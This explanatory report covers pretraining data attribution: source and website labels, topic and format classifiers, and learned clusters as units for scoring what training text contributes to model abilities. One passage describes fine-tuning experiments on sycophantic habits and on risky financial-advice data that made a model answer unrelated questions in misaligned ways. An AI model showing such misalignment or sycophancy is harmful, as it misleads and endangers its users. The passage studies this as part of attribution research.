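# Source labels and learned text clusters as units of pretraining data attribution

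## What does it mean to attribute a model's abilities to a group of pretraining text?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge and many of its abilities during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining data attribution is the attempt to identify which of that text is responsible for a given ability or behavior. Researchers often sort the text into groups and then score each group, and the same text can be grouped in many ways.

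Take one web page, a tutorial on balancing chemical equations. It entered the corpus through Common Crawl, a foundation that copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. Depending on how a researcher sorts, the page lands in any of these groups:

| Way of sorting | Group that holds the page | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl | A record of which dataset or collection supplied the page |
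| Website | The page's host name | The URL |
| Topic | Science & Technology | A classifier's label for the subject matter |
| Format | Tutorial | A classifier's label for the kind of page |
| Bin | Science & Technology with Tutorial | The topic and format labels together |
| Embedding cluster | Cluster 17 | Similarity of the text to other texts |
| Gradient cluster | Another numbered cluster | The direction in which the page pushes a model's parameters during training |

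The topic and format names come from WebOrganizer, a scheme of 24 topics and 24 formats that Wettig, Lo and colleagues built for web text (*Organize the Web*, 2025). The number 17 is arbitrary because clusters come without names.

A partition is a division that puts every document in exactly one group. None of the partitions in the table is truer than the others. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes a group as one cell in a partition, not an intrinsic attribute of the document.

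Papers in this field use the word "domain" in two senses. It usually means any group of documents, such as GitHub, science text or cluster 17, but it can also mean the host name in a web address. Wettig and colleagues use "domain" for the first sense and "URL domain" for the second. To avoid confusion, this report uses "group" for any set of documents that receives one score or one weight, "website" for a host name, and "source" for the dataset or collection a document came from.

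### The counterfactual question

To attribute a model's ability to a group of pretraining text is to say how the model would have differed if that text had been missing or had been given more or less weight in training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports what a model wrote. For example, a search engine can find a page that agrees with a model's answer about chemistry, but the match does not show that the model learned the answer from that page.

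The counterfactual has several versions. Let $f$ be some measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a chemistry exam (loss measures prediction error, so lower is better), and let $\theta$ be the parameters that training produced. The effect of removing a group $S$ is $f(\theta_{-S}) - f(\theta)$. The effect of reweighting it is a slope, the rate at which $f$ changes as the weight on $S$ rises slightly above its present value. The effect of replacing one mixture of groups $w$ with another mixture $w'$ is $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$. Matlin and colleagues argue in their position paper that an estimate of one of these effects does not support a claim about another. A slope describes the effect of a very small change in weight and may mislead about a large one. And if a developer drops every tutorial but keeps the token budget fixed, other text replaces the tutorials, so the result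 depends partly on that text.

How much a text contributes to an ability also depends on when the model trains on it. Text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and other text may become useful only later in training. For this reason Ai2, the institute whose open data and models made one such study possible, warns against treating attribution results as a guide to choosing training data. For example, evidence that literature supports social reasoning does not yet justify adding more literature.

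The phrase "the model" is also ambiguous, because two training runs on the same dataset can yield different models when the starting parameters and the order of the data are random (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, 2025). As *MAGIC* (2025) makes explicit, standard attribution methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how one particular finished model would have turned out. So a claim that tutorials support chemistry ability is usually about the training procedure.

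### Adding up document scores

The direct test is to retrain without the group and measure again. At pretraining scale, doing this for many groups takes far too much compute, so researchers estimate the result from a model they already have. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates how $f$ would change if a document were removed or given more weight. This estimate is the document's influence score.

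Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the version for groups. Suppose there are $N$ training examples, each with weight $1/N$ in the training loss. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to every example in $S$. At $\epsilon = -1/N$ the group has vanished from the training objective, so removal is a finite step along a path of reweightings. The influence function replaces the path with a straight line, twice over: once for how the parameters shift, and once for how $f$ responds to the shift. The result is

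$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta),$$

where $\ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$ is the loss on example $z_i$ at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$.

The two gradients, marked $\nabla$, are directions in parameter space. The one on the right is the direction in which the loss on a training document rises fastest, and training on that document pushes the parameters the opposite way. The one on the left is the corresponding direction for the target. If the two line up, training on the document also lowers the target loss. The inverse of $H$, the curvature of the training loss, appears between them and converts a push into an estimated movement of the parameters. The same push moves the parameters less in directions where the training loss rises steeply than in directions where it is flat. When $f$ is a loss, a positive $\hat{I}(S)$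 means that removing the group would make the model worse.

The curvature matrix of a large neural network may have no usable inverse. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of replacing the matrix with an approximation and adding a small constant to the approximation's diagonal, which guarantees that an inverse exists.

Some studies average the document scores instead of summing them. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, score each of 576 bins against a benchmark with

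$$\text{mean influence of } S = \frac{1}{|S|\,|Q|}\,\sum_{i \in S}\,\sum_{q \in Q} \text{score}(i, q).$$

Here $S$ is the bin, $Q$ is the benchmark's set of questions, $|S|$ and $|Q|$ are their sizes, and $\text{score}(i, q)$ is the influence score of document $i$ on question $q$. The sum and the mean can rank groups differently, because a huge group of mildly useful pages can have the largest sum but an unremarkable mean. The sum is better for asking what deleting the whole group would do, and the mean is better for asking which kind of page has the most influence per document.

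Either way, the group's score is built from separate document scores, which is a weakness. Heo and colleagues stress that additivity comes from the linear approximation and that the effects of real retraining need not add up. Two near-identical tutorials each look valuable, but adding both helps about as much as adding one, so the sum overstates the gain. When all the copies are removed at once, the sum tends to understate what the model loses. Choi and colleagues add that a group total near zero can mean either that no member matters much or that strong members have opposite effects that cancel.

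### Regressing performance on mixtures

The second approach does train new models, but small ones. It comes from research on data mixing, the choice of what share of the training tokens each group supplies. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 proxy models, which are small models meant to predict how a change of data would affect a larger one. Each had one million parameters and saw a billion tokens, and each received a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile, an early open corpus. They then fitted an equation that predicts a target $y$, in this case the loss on ordinary web text, from the shares $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

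$$y = \omega_0 + \omega_1 x_1 + \dots + \omega_n x_n + \varepsilon.$$

The last term is error. The fitted coefficients $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n$ serve as the attributions, as *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) states explicitly.

Because the shares must total one, adding the same constant to every coefficient can be offset by changing the intercept $\omega_0$, so only differences between coefficients are meaningful. Suppose the coefficient for tutorials is −0.4 and the one for news is 0.1. Moving five percentage points of the token budget from news to tutorials then changes the predicted loss by 0.05 × (−0.4 − 0.1), a fall of 0.025. This calculation predicts the effect of replacing news with tutorials, but not the effect of removing tutorials without replacing them.

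The equation also assumes that a group's contribution stays the same whatever else is in the mixture. Liu and colleagues compared it with a more flexible model built from decision trees, testing both on 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on mixtures not used to fit either one. The linear equation ranked those mixtures well, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and actual order, but the trees reached 0.97. One plausible reason for the difference is that groups interact, in which case a single number per group can't fully describe what each group contributes.

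Giving a group of text more weight can improve a model's score even if that group didn't cause the ability being tested. Suppose a developer raises the share of tutorials in the pretraining data and the model's exam score improves. The new mixture helped, but the improvement might be due as much to the reduction in other text, or to some trait that the tutorials happen to share, such as clean formatting. Showing that the tutorials caused the ability requires a comparison that rules out these alternatives.

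### Why use groups at all

One reason to attribute abilities to groups of text is the size of pretraining corpora. Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the social-reasoning study by Matlin and colleagues, holds about 1.26 billion distinct documents. *TiKMiX* (2025) computes influence for whole groups, on the grounds that scoring individual examples would take too much compute at pretraining scale. The formula above makes this possible because it uses only the sum of the gradients of a group's members. Regression depends on groups even more, since nobody can train enough proxy models to estimate a billion separate coefficients.

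The other reason is that influence scores are noisy. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the same example's score differs greatly from one random seed to another. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates two causes. Retraining on identical data gives varying outcomes, and the attribution methods add their own randomness, for instance when they compress gradients with random projections. The usual remedy is to average over several retrainings, five in one well-known case, and over several runs of the attribution method. Averaging over the many documents in a group can also help, but it will not remove an error shared by all the scores from one training run.

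Single-document scores can fail badly in fine-tuning, the shorter training stage after pretraining. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples for their contribution to habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-scoring tenth and retraining generally reduced these habits no more than removing a random tenth. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Noise may not be the only reason, since Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already instilled many of these habits.

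Their control experiment is more informative about groups. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless chats, and removed half of the mixture by various rules. Without any removal, 18.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Random removal lowered the rate to 13.9%, a gradient-based influence method lowered it to 12.2%, and removing everything with the financial source label lowered it to zero. The experiment was bound to favor that label, because all the harm came from one source by design. Still, it suggests how effective removing a group can be when the group contains exactly the examples that cause the behavior.

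However, coarser units are not always better. In the position paper, Matlin and colleagues discuss work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a small model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of the corpus reduced it by a third but damaged the model's fluency. Suppressing particular tokens during training worked better, cutting toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Whole documents mixed toxic passages with harmless ones, and larger groups would have mixed them further.

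### The partition comes before the score

Source and website labels come with the data, and topic and format labels come from a scheme that people wrote, but clusters are computed by an algorithm. The algorithm can group documents by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained encoder model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Each document can be treated as a point in space, with chemistry tutorials near one another and far from celebrity news. The usual grouping algorithm is k-means. The researcher picks a number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centers among the points. It then assigns each document to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its documents, and repeats these two steps until little changes. K-means can also group documents by their gradients, in which case each cluster contains documents that push the model's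 parameters in similar directions, whatever their topics.

Normalized mutual information, or NMI, measures how much one partition reveals about another. For partitions $A$ and $B$ a common form is

$$\mathrm{NMI}(A;B) = \frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)}.$$

Here $H(A)$ is the entropy of $A$ (not the curvature matrix above), which measures the uncertainty about which group of $A$ a randomly drawn document belongs to. $I(A;B)$ is how much that uncertainty falls once we know the document's group in $B$. The measure is 1 when the partitions are identical except for the names of their groups, and 0 when knowing a document's group in one doesn't help in guessing its group in the other. Wettig and colleagues found a value of about 0.10 between their topics and their formats, so knowing that a page is about science tells us very little about whether it is a tutorial, a forum thread or a news story.

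Both approaches to attribution take a partition of the text as given. Influence methods can score individual documents without one, but they need groups to produce group scores, and a regression needs groups to define its variables. Xu and colleagues observe that most studies fix the partition and then optimize the weights, and that better optimization cannot recover distinctions the partition has removed. For example, if tutorials and gossip are both grouped under Common Crawl, they share one score. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) provides early evidence that the choice of partition matters. It compared random groups with k-means groups built from raw features, from a model's internal representations and from gradients, and reported that both the grouping method and the group size can significantly change how well attribution performs. A study's conclusion that a certain kind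 of text supports a certain ability may therefore depend on how the text was grouped, as well as on the model and its data.

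## What do source and website labels capture?

A provenance label records where a document came from. Such labels are the easiest way to partition a corpus, because whoever collects the text usually notes its origin anyway. The broadest label is the name of a dataset, such as FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. Some datasets combine several sources. The Pile has 22, and SlimPajama, a later open corpus, has seven: Common Crawl, C4 (a filtered subset of Common Crawl), GitHub, Wikipedia, arXiv, Stack Exchange and books. Website labels are finer than source labels.

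These levels overlap. A Wikipedia article has the source label "Wikipedia" in SlimPajama, but in a corpus built only from a web crawl, its source is Common Crawl, and Wikipedia is one of millions of websites.

Source labels were more informative when developers assembled corpora from many collections. As Wettig and colleagues point out, newer datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM draw on Common Crawl alone, so every document in them has the same source. Grouping documents by website instead creates too many groups. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer.

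Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found a similar skew in DCLM, where the top 0.2% of websites supply 42% of the text and the top 2% supply 65%. Yet even the largest sites each hold only a small share of the text. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, found that English Wikipedia makes up just 0.36% of the characters in a random sample of RefinedWeb, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl. A researcher who wants one score per website must either leave out the small sites, which together hold much of the text, or accept many scores based on a handful of documents.

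### Attribution by source

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which documents influence a model when it solves simple mathematical problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the full training set would have taken too much compute, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, distributed much like the training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points or the solution of a linear equation. For every question, they used an influence function to rank all 5 million documents by their estimated influence on the model's own worked answer.

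They then looked up the sources of the top-ranked documents. For reasoning, Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was about ten times as common among these documents as in the training data. Other code sources were about twice as common as in the training data, both in the top 50 documents and in the top 50,000. For factual questions, the leading sources included Wikipedia and trivia.

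Code sources were also over-represented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents with the most negative influence, which made the model's answer less likely. The ranking therefore shows that these sources can have a strong influence in either direction, but not that Stack Exchange teaches models to reason. The total influence of all Stack Exchange documents could still be close to zero, so the ranking alone is not a reason for a developer to add more of them.

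Whether a document demonstrates a procedure may matter more than its source. For the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 100 documents for code or formulas that show how to compute a slope. They found some for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Such procedures can appear on any website, and Stack Exchange may rank high only because it contains so many. The scores also estimate changes in the probability of an answer, and nobody repeated the pretraining without Stack Exchange to check the effect on accuracy.

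In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on a pool of open datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time, and tracked the loss on three sets of probe texts for code, mathematics and general knowledge. The seven datasets they removed included FineWeb-Edu, Wikipedia, StarCoder (source code) and OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages). The rise in loss from leaving out a dataset is the removal effect defined in the previous section. They sampled tokens from each dataset with equal probability because FineWeb-Edu would otherwise have dominated through its size.

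Removing FineWeb-Edu hurt performance most on all three probe sets. Removing StarCoder hurt both code and mathematics, while the mathematical datasets mainly helped mathematics. StarCoder helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code, which was surprising because the common view had been that mathematical text is especially useful for coding. Wikipedia added little to code or mathematics, but Zhao and colleagues still consider it necessary as a reliable source of facts.

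The StarCoder result fits the influence rankings of Ruis and colleagues, and it is stronger evidence because it comes from actually removing data. The FineWeb-Edu result is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the dataset's breadth, since it covers many subjects and connects them. But they also used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to build the probe sets, keeping only texts it rated as highly educational, so the probe texts necessarily resemble FineWeb-Edu in at least one respect. And if breadth is the explanation, the label is too coarse to show which of the many kinds of page in FineWeb-Edu produced the result.

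### Single websites as the unit

No one can retrain a model once for each of 10,000 websites. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, avoided the cost by using models that other people had already trained. They took 90 public language models and measured each one's loss on text from 9,841 websites. They then calculated, for each website $j$, how closely the models' losses on that site track their errors on a benchmark:

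$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \mathrm{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\bigl(\mathrm{rank}_j(x_{k,j}) - \mathrm{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\bigr).$$

Here $y_k$ is the benchmark error of model $k$, and $x_{k,j}$ is its loss on website $j$, which the formula converts into a rank among the 90 models. The sum is large when the models that make more errors on the benchmark also predict the site's text worse. To choose training data, Thrush and colleagues start with the website with the highest $\gamma_j$ and work down the list, taking every page once, until they have enough tokens. In an optional step, they train a simple classifier to tell the chosen websites from the rest and use it to pick individual pages.

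The version with the classifier worked well at small scale. Across eight benchmarks, 160-million-parameter models trained on the selected pages had an average rank of 1.75, where 1 is best, compared with 3.75 for models trained without any selection. In later experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method helped on a raw pool of web text but not on a heavily filtered one. This difference was predictable from the correlations, which ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw pool but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered pool, where they gave little basis for choosing one website over another.

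A high $\gamma_j$ does not mean that a website gave the models their ability, because the 90 models differ in size, design and training data all at once, and many may never have been trained on the site. The training runs provide causal evidence only about the whole selection of pages, which was better than a random one.

Thrush and colleagues also found that choosing pages worked slightly better than choosing whole websites. Shum and colleagues examined this more closely with one-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. Random selection gave an average score of 28.1 on seven tasks, and selecting whole websites by perplexity correlation gave 28.6. A page classifier trained on those website scores reached 29.3. Their own method, which computes a similar score for individual documents and trains its classifier on those scores, reached 33.4.

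Shum and colleagues give two reasons why whole websites did so poorly. First, both good and poor sites mix good pages with bad ones. Second, about 1,500 websites were enough to fill the token budget, so sites with middling correlations, apparently including Wikipedia, dropped out, while *The Guardian* rose from 0.12% of the text to 1.12%. The jump to 33.4 is not due to the finer unit alone, because the document-level method also used a different scoring rule and six models from one family instead of about 90 mixed ones. The much smaller step from 28.6 to 29.3 is a cleaner comparison.

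### How much information a label carries

Researchers can also test what a label captures by showing it to the model during pretraining. They place metadata, such as the URL, in front of each document. The model does not have to predict the metadata, but it can use it to predict the text that follows. If the model then learns faster, the label provides useful information that the model could not easily work out from the text.

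*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tests whether putting metadata before each document speeds up pretraining, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu. With full URLs, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average that ordinary training reached after 100 billion, but this gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. WebOrganizer's topic and format labels did not speed up training, and neither did a coarse quality score.

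Taken alone, this suggests that provenance carries information that content categories miss, but Gao and colleagues had earlier reached a different conclusion using metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo). They put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. When they replaced the website's name with a two- or three-word topic written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", the result was almost as good.

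Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, using the same string for every page of that site, with no loss in performance. The labels only needed to show which pages came from the same site.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) suggests the most likely explanation for the conflict over topics, which is how fine the labels are. WebOrganizer has 576 combinations of topic and format, whereas a language model that writes its own labels can produce any number. With free-form topic and format labels, the model passed the 100-billion-token baseline using 20 billion fewer tokens. Similarly, a quality score with three levels had no effect, but with one at least ten times finer, the model matched the baseline after 60 billion tokens.

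| Label in front of the text | Average in Gao and colleagues | Average in *Beyond URLs* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Website | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Random string for each website | 56.7 | – |
| Last part of the website's name, such as "org" | 56.2 | – |
| Path after the website's name | – | 46.9 |
| Free-form labels from a language model | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| WebOrganizer's 576 topic-and-format pairs | – | 46.7 |

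The two columns use different benchmarks, so results can only be compared within a column. The differences are small, and Gao and colleagues trained only one model per setting.

The path, which is everything after the website's name, is usually different for every page, yet it helped less than the website did, so a label's fineness can't fully explain how much it helps. A label unique to one document gives no information about which documents belong together. According to *Beyond URLs*, the website tends to indicate a page's format and quality, while the path tends to indicate its topic. The path often works as a short summary of the page, and the model can copy words from it. A full URL therefore provides more than provenance, and the gain from using it overstates the benefit of provenance alone. In the *Beyond URLs* runs, the website by itself gave about half of that gain.

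Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. When *URLs Help, Topics Guide* repeated the MeCo recipe, the model did no better than with ordinary training. The paper suggests that differences in the datasets, models or evaluation software may explain why its result differed from MeCo's. It also found that adding WebOrganizer's labels to full URLs cancelled the benefit of the URLs. It suggests that the groups a model infers from URLs may not match the predefined categories, so the two labels give conflicting signals.

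None of these experiments attributes an ability to a group. If a model learns faster when it sees website names, that is evidence that websites differ in ways that help it predict text, but it doesn't show which websites an ability came from.

### The case for provenance labels

The main advantage of a provenance label is that someone recorded it, so two researchers with the same corpus and metadata get the same partition without having to agree on a classifier, an embedding model or a number of clusters.

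Source labels also make it easier for people to act on an attribution. A publisher can license its website to a developer, and an auditor can check whether a dataset includes it, but a learned text cluster has no owner. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. An audit by Longpre and colleagues (2024), summarized in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 websites that supply the most tokens to three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of websites from the same corpora. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers applied such rules retroactively, deleting pages from websites that now block popular AI crawlers even though the pages were already in the public datasets they used.

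Removing a website from the training data does not always remove what a model can learn from it, though. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu with and without the websites that had opted out, which held 8% of the tokens. Average scores on general knowledge were 42.5 with these websites and 42.8 without them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6. Scores did not fall even on questions about politics and recent changes to facts, where news articles should help most.

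Fan and colleagues attribute this result to other sites republishing the articles or reporting the same facts, which is a more plausible explanation than news contributing nothing to a model's knowledge of current affairs. They found long verbatim passages from *The New York Times* in 0.354% of documents before the opted-out websites were removed and in 0.267% afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Removal may do more harm where fewer copies exist. Excluding major medical publishers lowered performance on biomedical questions, and models trained without the opted-out sites were worse at handling facts from tables and lists.

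### The case against provenance labels

A source label combines topic, format, quality and whatever filtering the collectors applied. If removing Stack Exchange makes a model worse at mathematics, the cause could be the loss of the programming content, the question-and-answer format, the step-by-step explanations or the voting that moves good answers to the top. These all disappear together, so their effects cannot be separated. Website labels are narrower but have the same problem. In the experiments of Shum and colleagues, for example, quality varied within sites.

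A source label bundles the most together when the source is a web crawl. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation for OLMo-2, an open model, showing that web text made up 95.5% of its training mixture. Partitioning by source would put nearly all of that model's training text in one group, with a single score.

Source labels can also split text that belongs together. Luo and colleagues came across this while working on a different problem, that of estimating the sources of a model's training data from the text it generates. Their method trains a classifier to recognize each source and measures how often it confuses one with another. It then classifies text generated by the model and solves for the mixture that best explains the results:

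$$\bar{p} \approx C^{\top}\pi.$$

The vector $\bar{p}$ holds the classifier's average predictions, and $\pi$ holds the unknown shares of the sources. Row $i$ of the matrix $C$ lists the average probability the classifier assigns to each label for text from source $i$.

When C4 and Common Crawl were merged into one web category, the method recovered the data mixture of Meta's LLaMA-1 7B with 95% accuracy, measured as one minus half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares. When the two had separate labels, accuracy fell to 42%, and for OLMo-1B it fell from 94% to 20%. Because C4 is a subset of Common Crawl, the classifier receives nearly the same kind of text under both labels, and the two rows of $C$ are almost identical. Shifting weight from one source to the other then barely changes $C^{\top}\pi$, so the method cannot determine from the generated text how much training data came from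 each.

The same duplication would distort the results of a study that removes one source at a time. C4 and Common Crawl could each appear unimportant because the other would still supply similar pages, but removing both would take away most of the model's web text.

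## How are groups learned from the text itself?

Source labels put nearly all of a web-crawled corpus in one group, so researchers who want to know which web text matters must divide it by content. They can cluster the documents and then work out what each cluster is about, or write a list of categories and train a classifier to sort the documents into them. Human decisions and language model outputs shape both methods at many points, and they determine which documents share a score.

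### Clustering in CLIMB

*CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a clustering pipeline from NVIDIA, also known as Nemotron-CLIMB. The researchers started with Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl divided into 20 quality levels, and kept only the highest level, about 500 billion tokens.

They embedded every document with stella_en_400M_v5, a model they chose for its speed and accuracy. They then ran k-means with 1,000 clusters, choosing a large number to keep each cluster narrow.

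Diao and colleagues next removed whole clusters that scored poorly. They had a large language model, Nemotron-340B, rate a million texts from 0 to 5 on writing quality, freedom from advertising, informational value and educational value. They trained small, fast classifiers on these ratings, used them to score the clusters, and dropped those that scored below 3, which left 240. They then merged clusters whose centers were close together, using a distance threshold of 1.5, which left 16 groups.

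Documents in dropped clusters belong to no group, so an attribution study based on these groups can't show whether advertising copy, for example, contributes to an ability. Dropping a poor cluster also discards the good pages in it. The merging threshold is hard to reuse in other work because another embedding model would space the same documents differently.

Diao and colleagues then added five existing collections as separate groups: FineWeb-Edu, Cosmopedia (text written by a language model), Python-Edu (Python code) and two sets of academic data. So five of the 21 "clusters" in their experiments are really sources. FineWeb-Edu also comes from Common Crawl, so the same web page could appear both there and in one of the 16 learned groups, in which case the groups would not be a strict partition.

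Diao and colleagues named the groups last. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 random documents from each group and had it list the four to seven most representative topics. GPT-4o described Cluster 8 as "Biology, Genetics, Astronomy, Climate Science" and FineWeb-Edu as "History, Culture, Economy, Energy, Market, Policy". The second description reads just like one for a learned cluster, although FineWeb-Edu is a source. Diao and colleagues present these names only as an aid to understanding.

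### Clustering in DataWeave

Peng, Zhuang and colleagues introduced DataWeave, a pipeline that relies more on language models, in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (2025), later retitled *Topic Over Source*. They applied it to the 591 million documents of SlimPajama, starting with embeddings from the model bge-base-en-v1.5.

K-means first divided the documents into 10,000 clusters and then grouped these into 300 larger ones. Peng and colleagues chose both numbers with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For a single document it is

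$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other documents in the same cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the documents in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the document is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. For the first stage, Peng and colleagues tried 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 clusters. The best score went to the smallest of these numbers, so an even smaller one might have done better. For the second stage they tried numbers from 100 to 600.

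GPT-4o then summarized each of the 10,000 clusters in at most 20 words, based on ten random documents from each. The summaries therefore drew on about 100,000 documents, or one in every 5,900. For each of the 300 larger clusters, GPT-4o produced a short topic name from 50 of these summaries. Many of the names overlapped, and some were much broader than others. For example, the names included both "Gaming" and "Entertainment".

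To fix this, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o merge the 300 topics into 12, a number they chose by judgment. The final topics are Technology, Science, Politics, Health, Lifestyle, Law, Entertainment, Education, Relationships, Finance, Community and Others. A cluster about salsa recipes, for example, became part of "Cooking" and then of "Lifestyle". They asked for topics that were distinct, easy to understand and as equal in size as possible, but Entertainment makes up 23.9% of the corpus and Relationships only 1.1%.

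Peng and colleagues checked the result by having GPT-4o rank the topics for individual documents. The top-ranked topic matched the DataWeave label for 57% of documents, and the label was in the top three for 81% and the top five for 90%. GPT-4o would therefore have put about 43% of documents in a different group, although Peng and colleagues take these figures as proof that the method works.

Some of these disagreements are reasonable, such as an article about oil producers that DataWeave put under Finance and GPT-4o put under Politics. Others look like mistakes. DataWeave put the history page of a Canadian women's service club under Politics, although GPT-4o's first choice was Community. DataWeave gives each document the topic of its cluster, so a page that is unlike its neighbors can easily get the wrong topic. GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge, because it named the topics.

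The table lists who or what made each choice in the two pipelines.

| Choice | CLIMB | DataWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Text to cluster | Researchers (top quality level of Nemotron-CC) | Researchers (all of SlimPajama) |
| Embedding model | Researchers | Researchers |
| First number of clusters | Researchers (1,000) | Silhouette score, from four values that researchers picked (10,000) |
| Clusters to discard | Classifiers trained on Nemotron-340B's ratings, with a threshold set by researchers | None |
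| Clusters to merge | Distance between centers, with a threshold set by researchers | K-means down to 300, then GPT-4o down to 12 |
| Final number of groups | 16, which follows from the distance threshold, and five collections that researchers added | Researchers (12) |
| Names | GPT-4o, after the groups were final | GPT-4o, before the last merge |

When the names are assigned matters most for attribution. Renaming a group in CLIMB would not move any documents. In DataWeave, GPT-4o merged the 300 topic clusters using only their names and sizes. If GPT-4o had chosen a different word for a cluster's name, all of that cluster's documents, about two million on average, could have ended up in a different group.

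### Designing categories first

For WebOrganizer, Wettig and colleagues wrote the categories before sorting any documents. They studied existing web classifications, including the volunteer-built directory Curlie and Google's advertising categories, and drafted broad topics and formats. They then had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, classify sample pages, reviewed its answers and revised the definitions. After several rounds, they settled on 24 topics and 24 formats.

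Wettig and colleagues revised some groups to make their sizes more even. They combined manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities, which were too rare to be separate topics, into one topic called Industrial. They revised other groups to make them easier for the language model to tell apart. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had difficulty distinguishing them.

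These definitions limit what a score can mean. Mathematics falls under Science & Technology, so a topic score can't separate the effect of mathematical text from that of biology text. Literature covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, but not most novels. A novel's format is Creative Writing, and its topic is whatever the story is about. For example, the labelling instructions assign a book excerpt about a first date to Social Life. If the labels follow these rules, a high score for Literature is evidence about writing on books and ideas but provides little evidence about fiction.

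Labelling the whole corpus with a 405-billion-parameter model would have been extremely expensive, so Wettig and colleagues used distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. They gave the large model a page's URL and text, five worked examples and the 24 categories in random order, each with a letter. They then recorded the probability it gave to each letter. For example, a page might be 70% Tutorial and 20% Knowledge Article. They trained two classifiers with 140 million parameters each, one for topics and one for formats, to reproduce these probabilities. Training began with a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model and finished with 80,000 labelled by the 405B model.

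On a validation set, the classifiers agreed with the large model, Llama, on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats. In the worst categories, agreement was 87.1% for topics and 80.5% for formats. These figures count only pages on which Llama was at least 75% confident, which excludes 14% of pages for topics and 21% for formats. Agreement is probably lower on the excluded pages because they are more ambiguous. The figures also measure agreement with Llama rather than with people. Llama itself gave the same answer for 98% of topics and 97% of formats when Wettig and colleagues changed the random order of the categories and examples.

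WebOrganizer's classifiers receive the URL as well as the text, so its groups do not depend on content alone. When Wettig and colleagues trained versions without the URL, agreement fell to 92.1% for topics and 88.9% for formats. The larger drop for formats fits the earlier evidence that a website's name often indicates format. Some format definitions also refer to a page's source. A Knowledge Article, for example, must come from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or from a reputable source. Two pages with similar text can therefore have different formats because of who published them, so a format score may partly reflect provenance. Using the text-only classifiers can reduce this effect, but some format definitions would still refer to the source.

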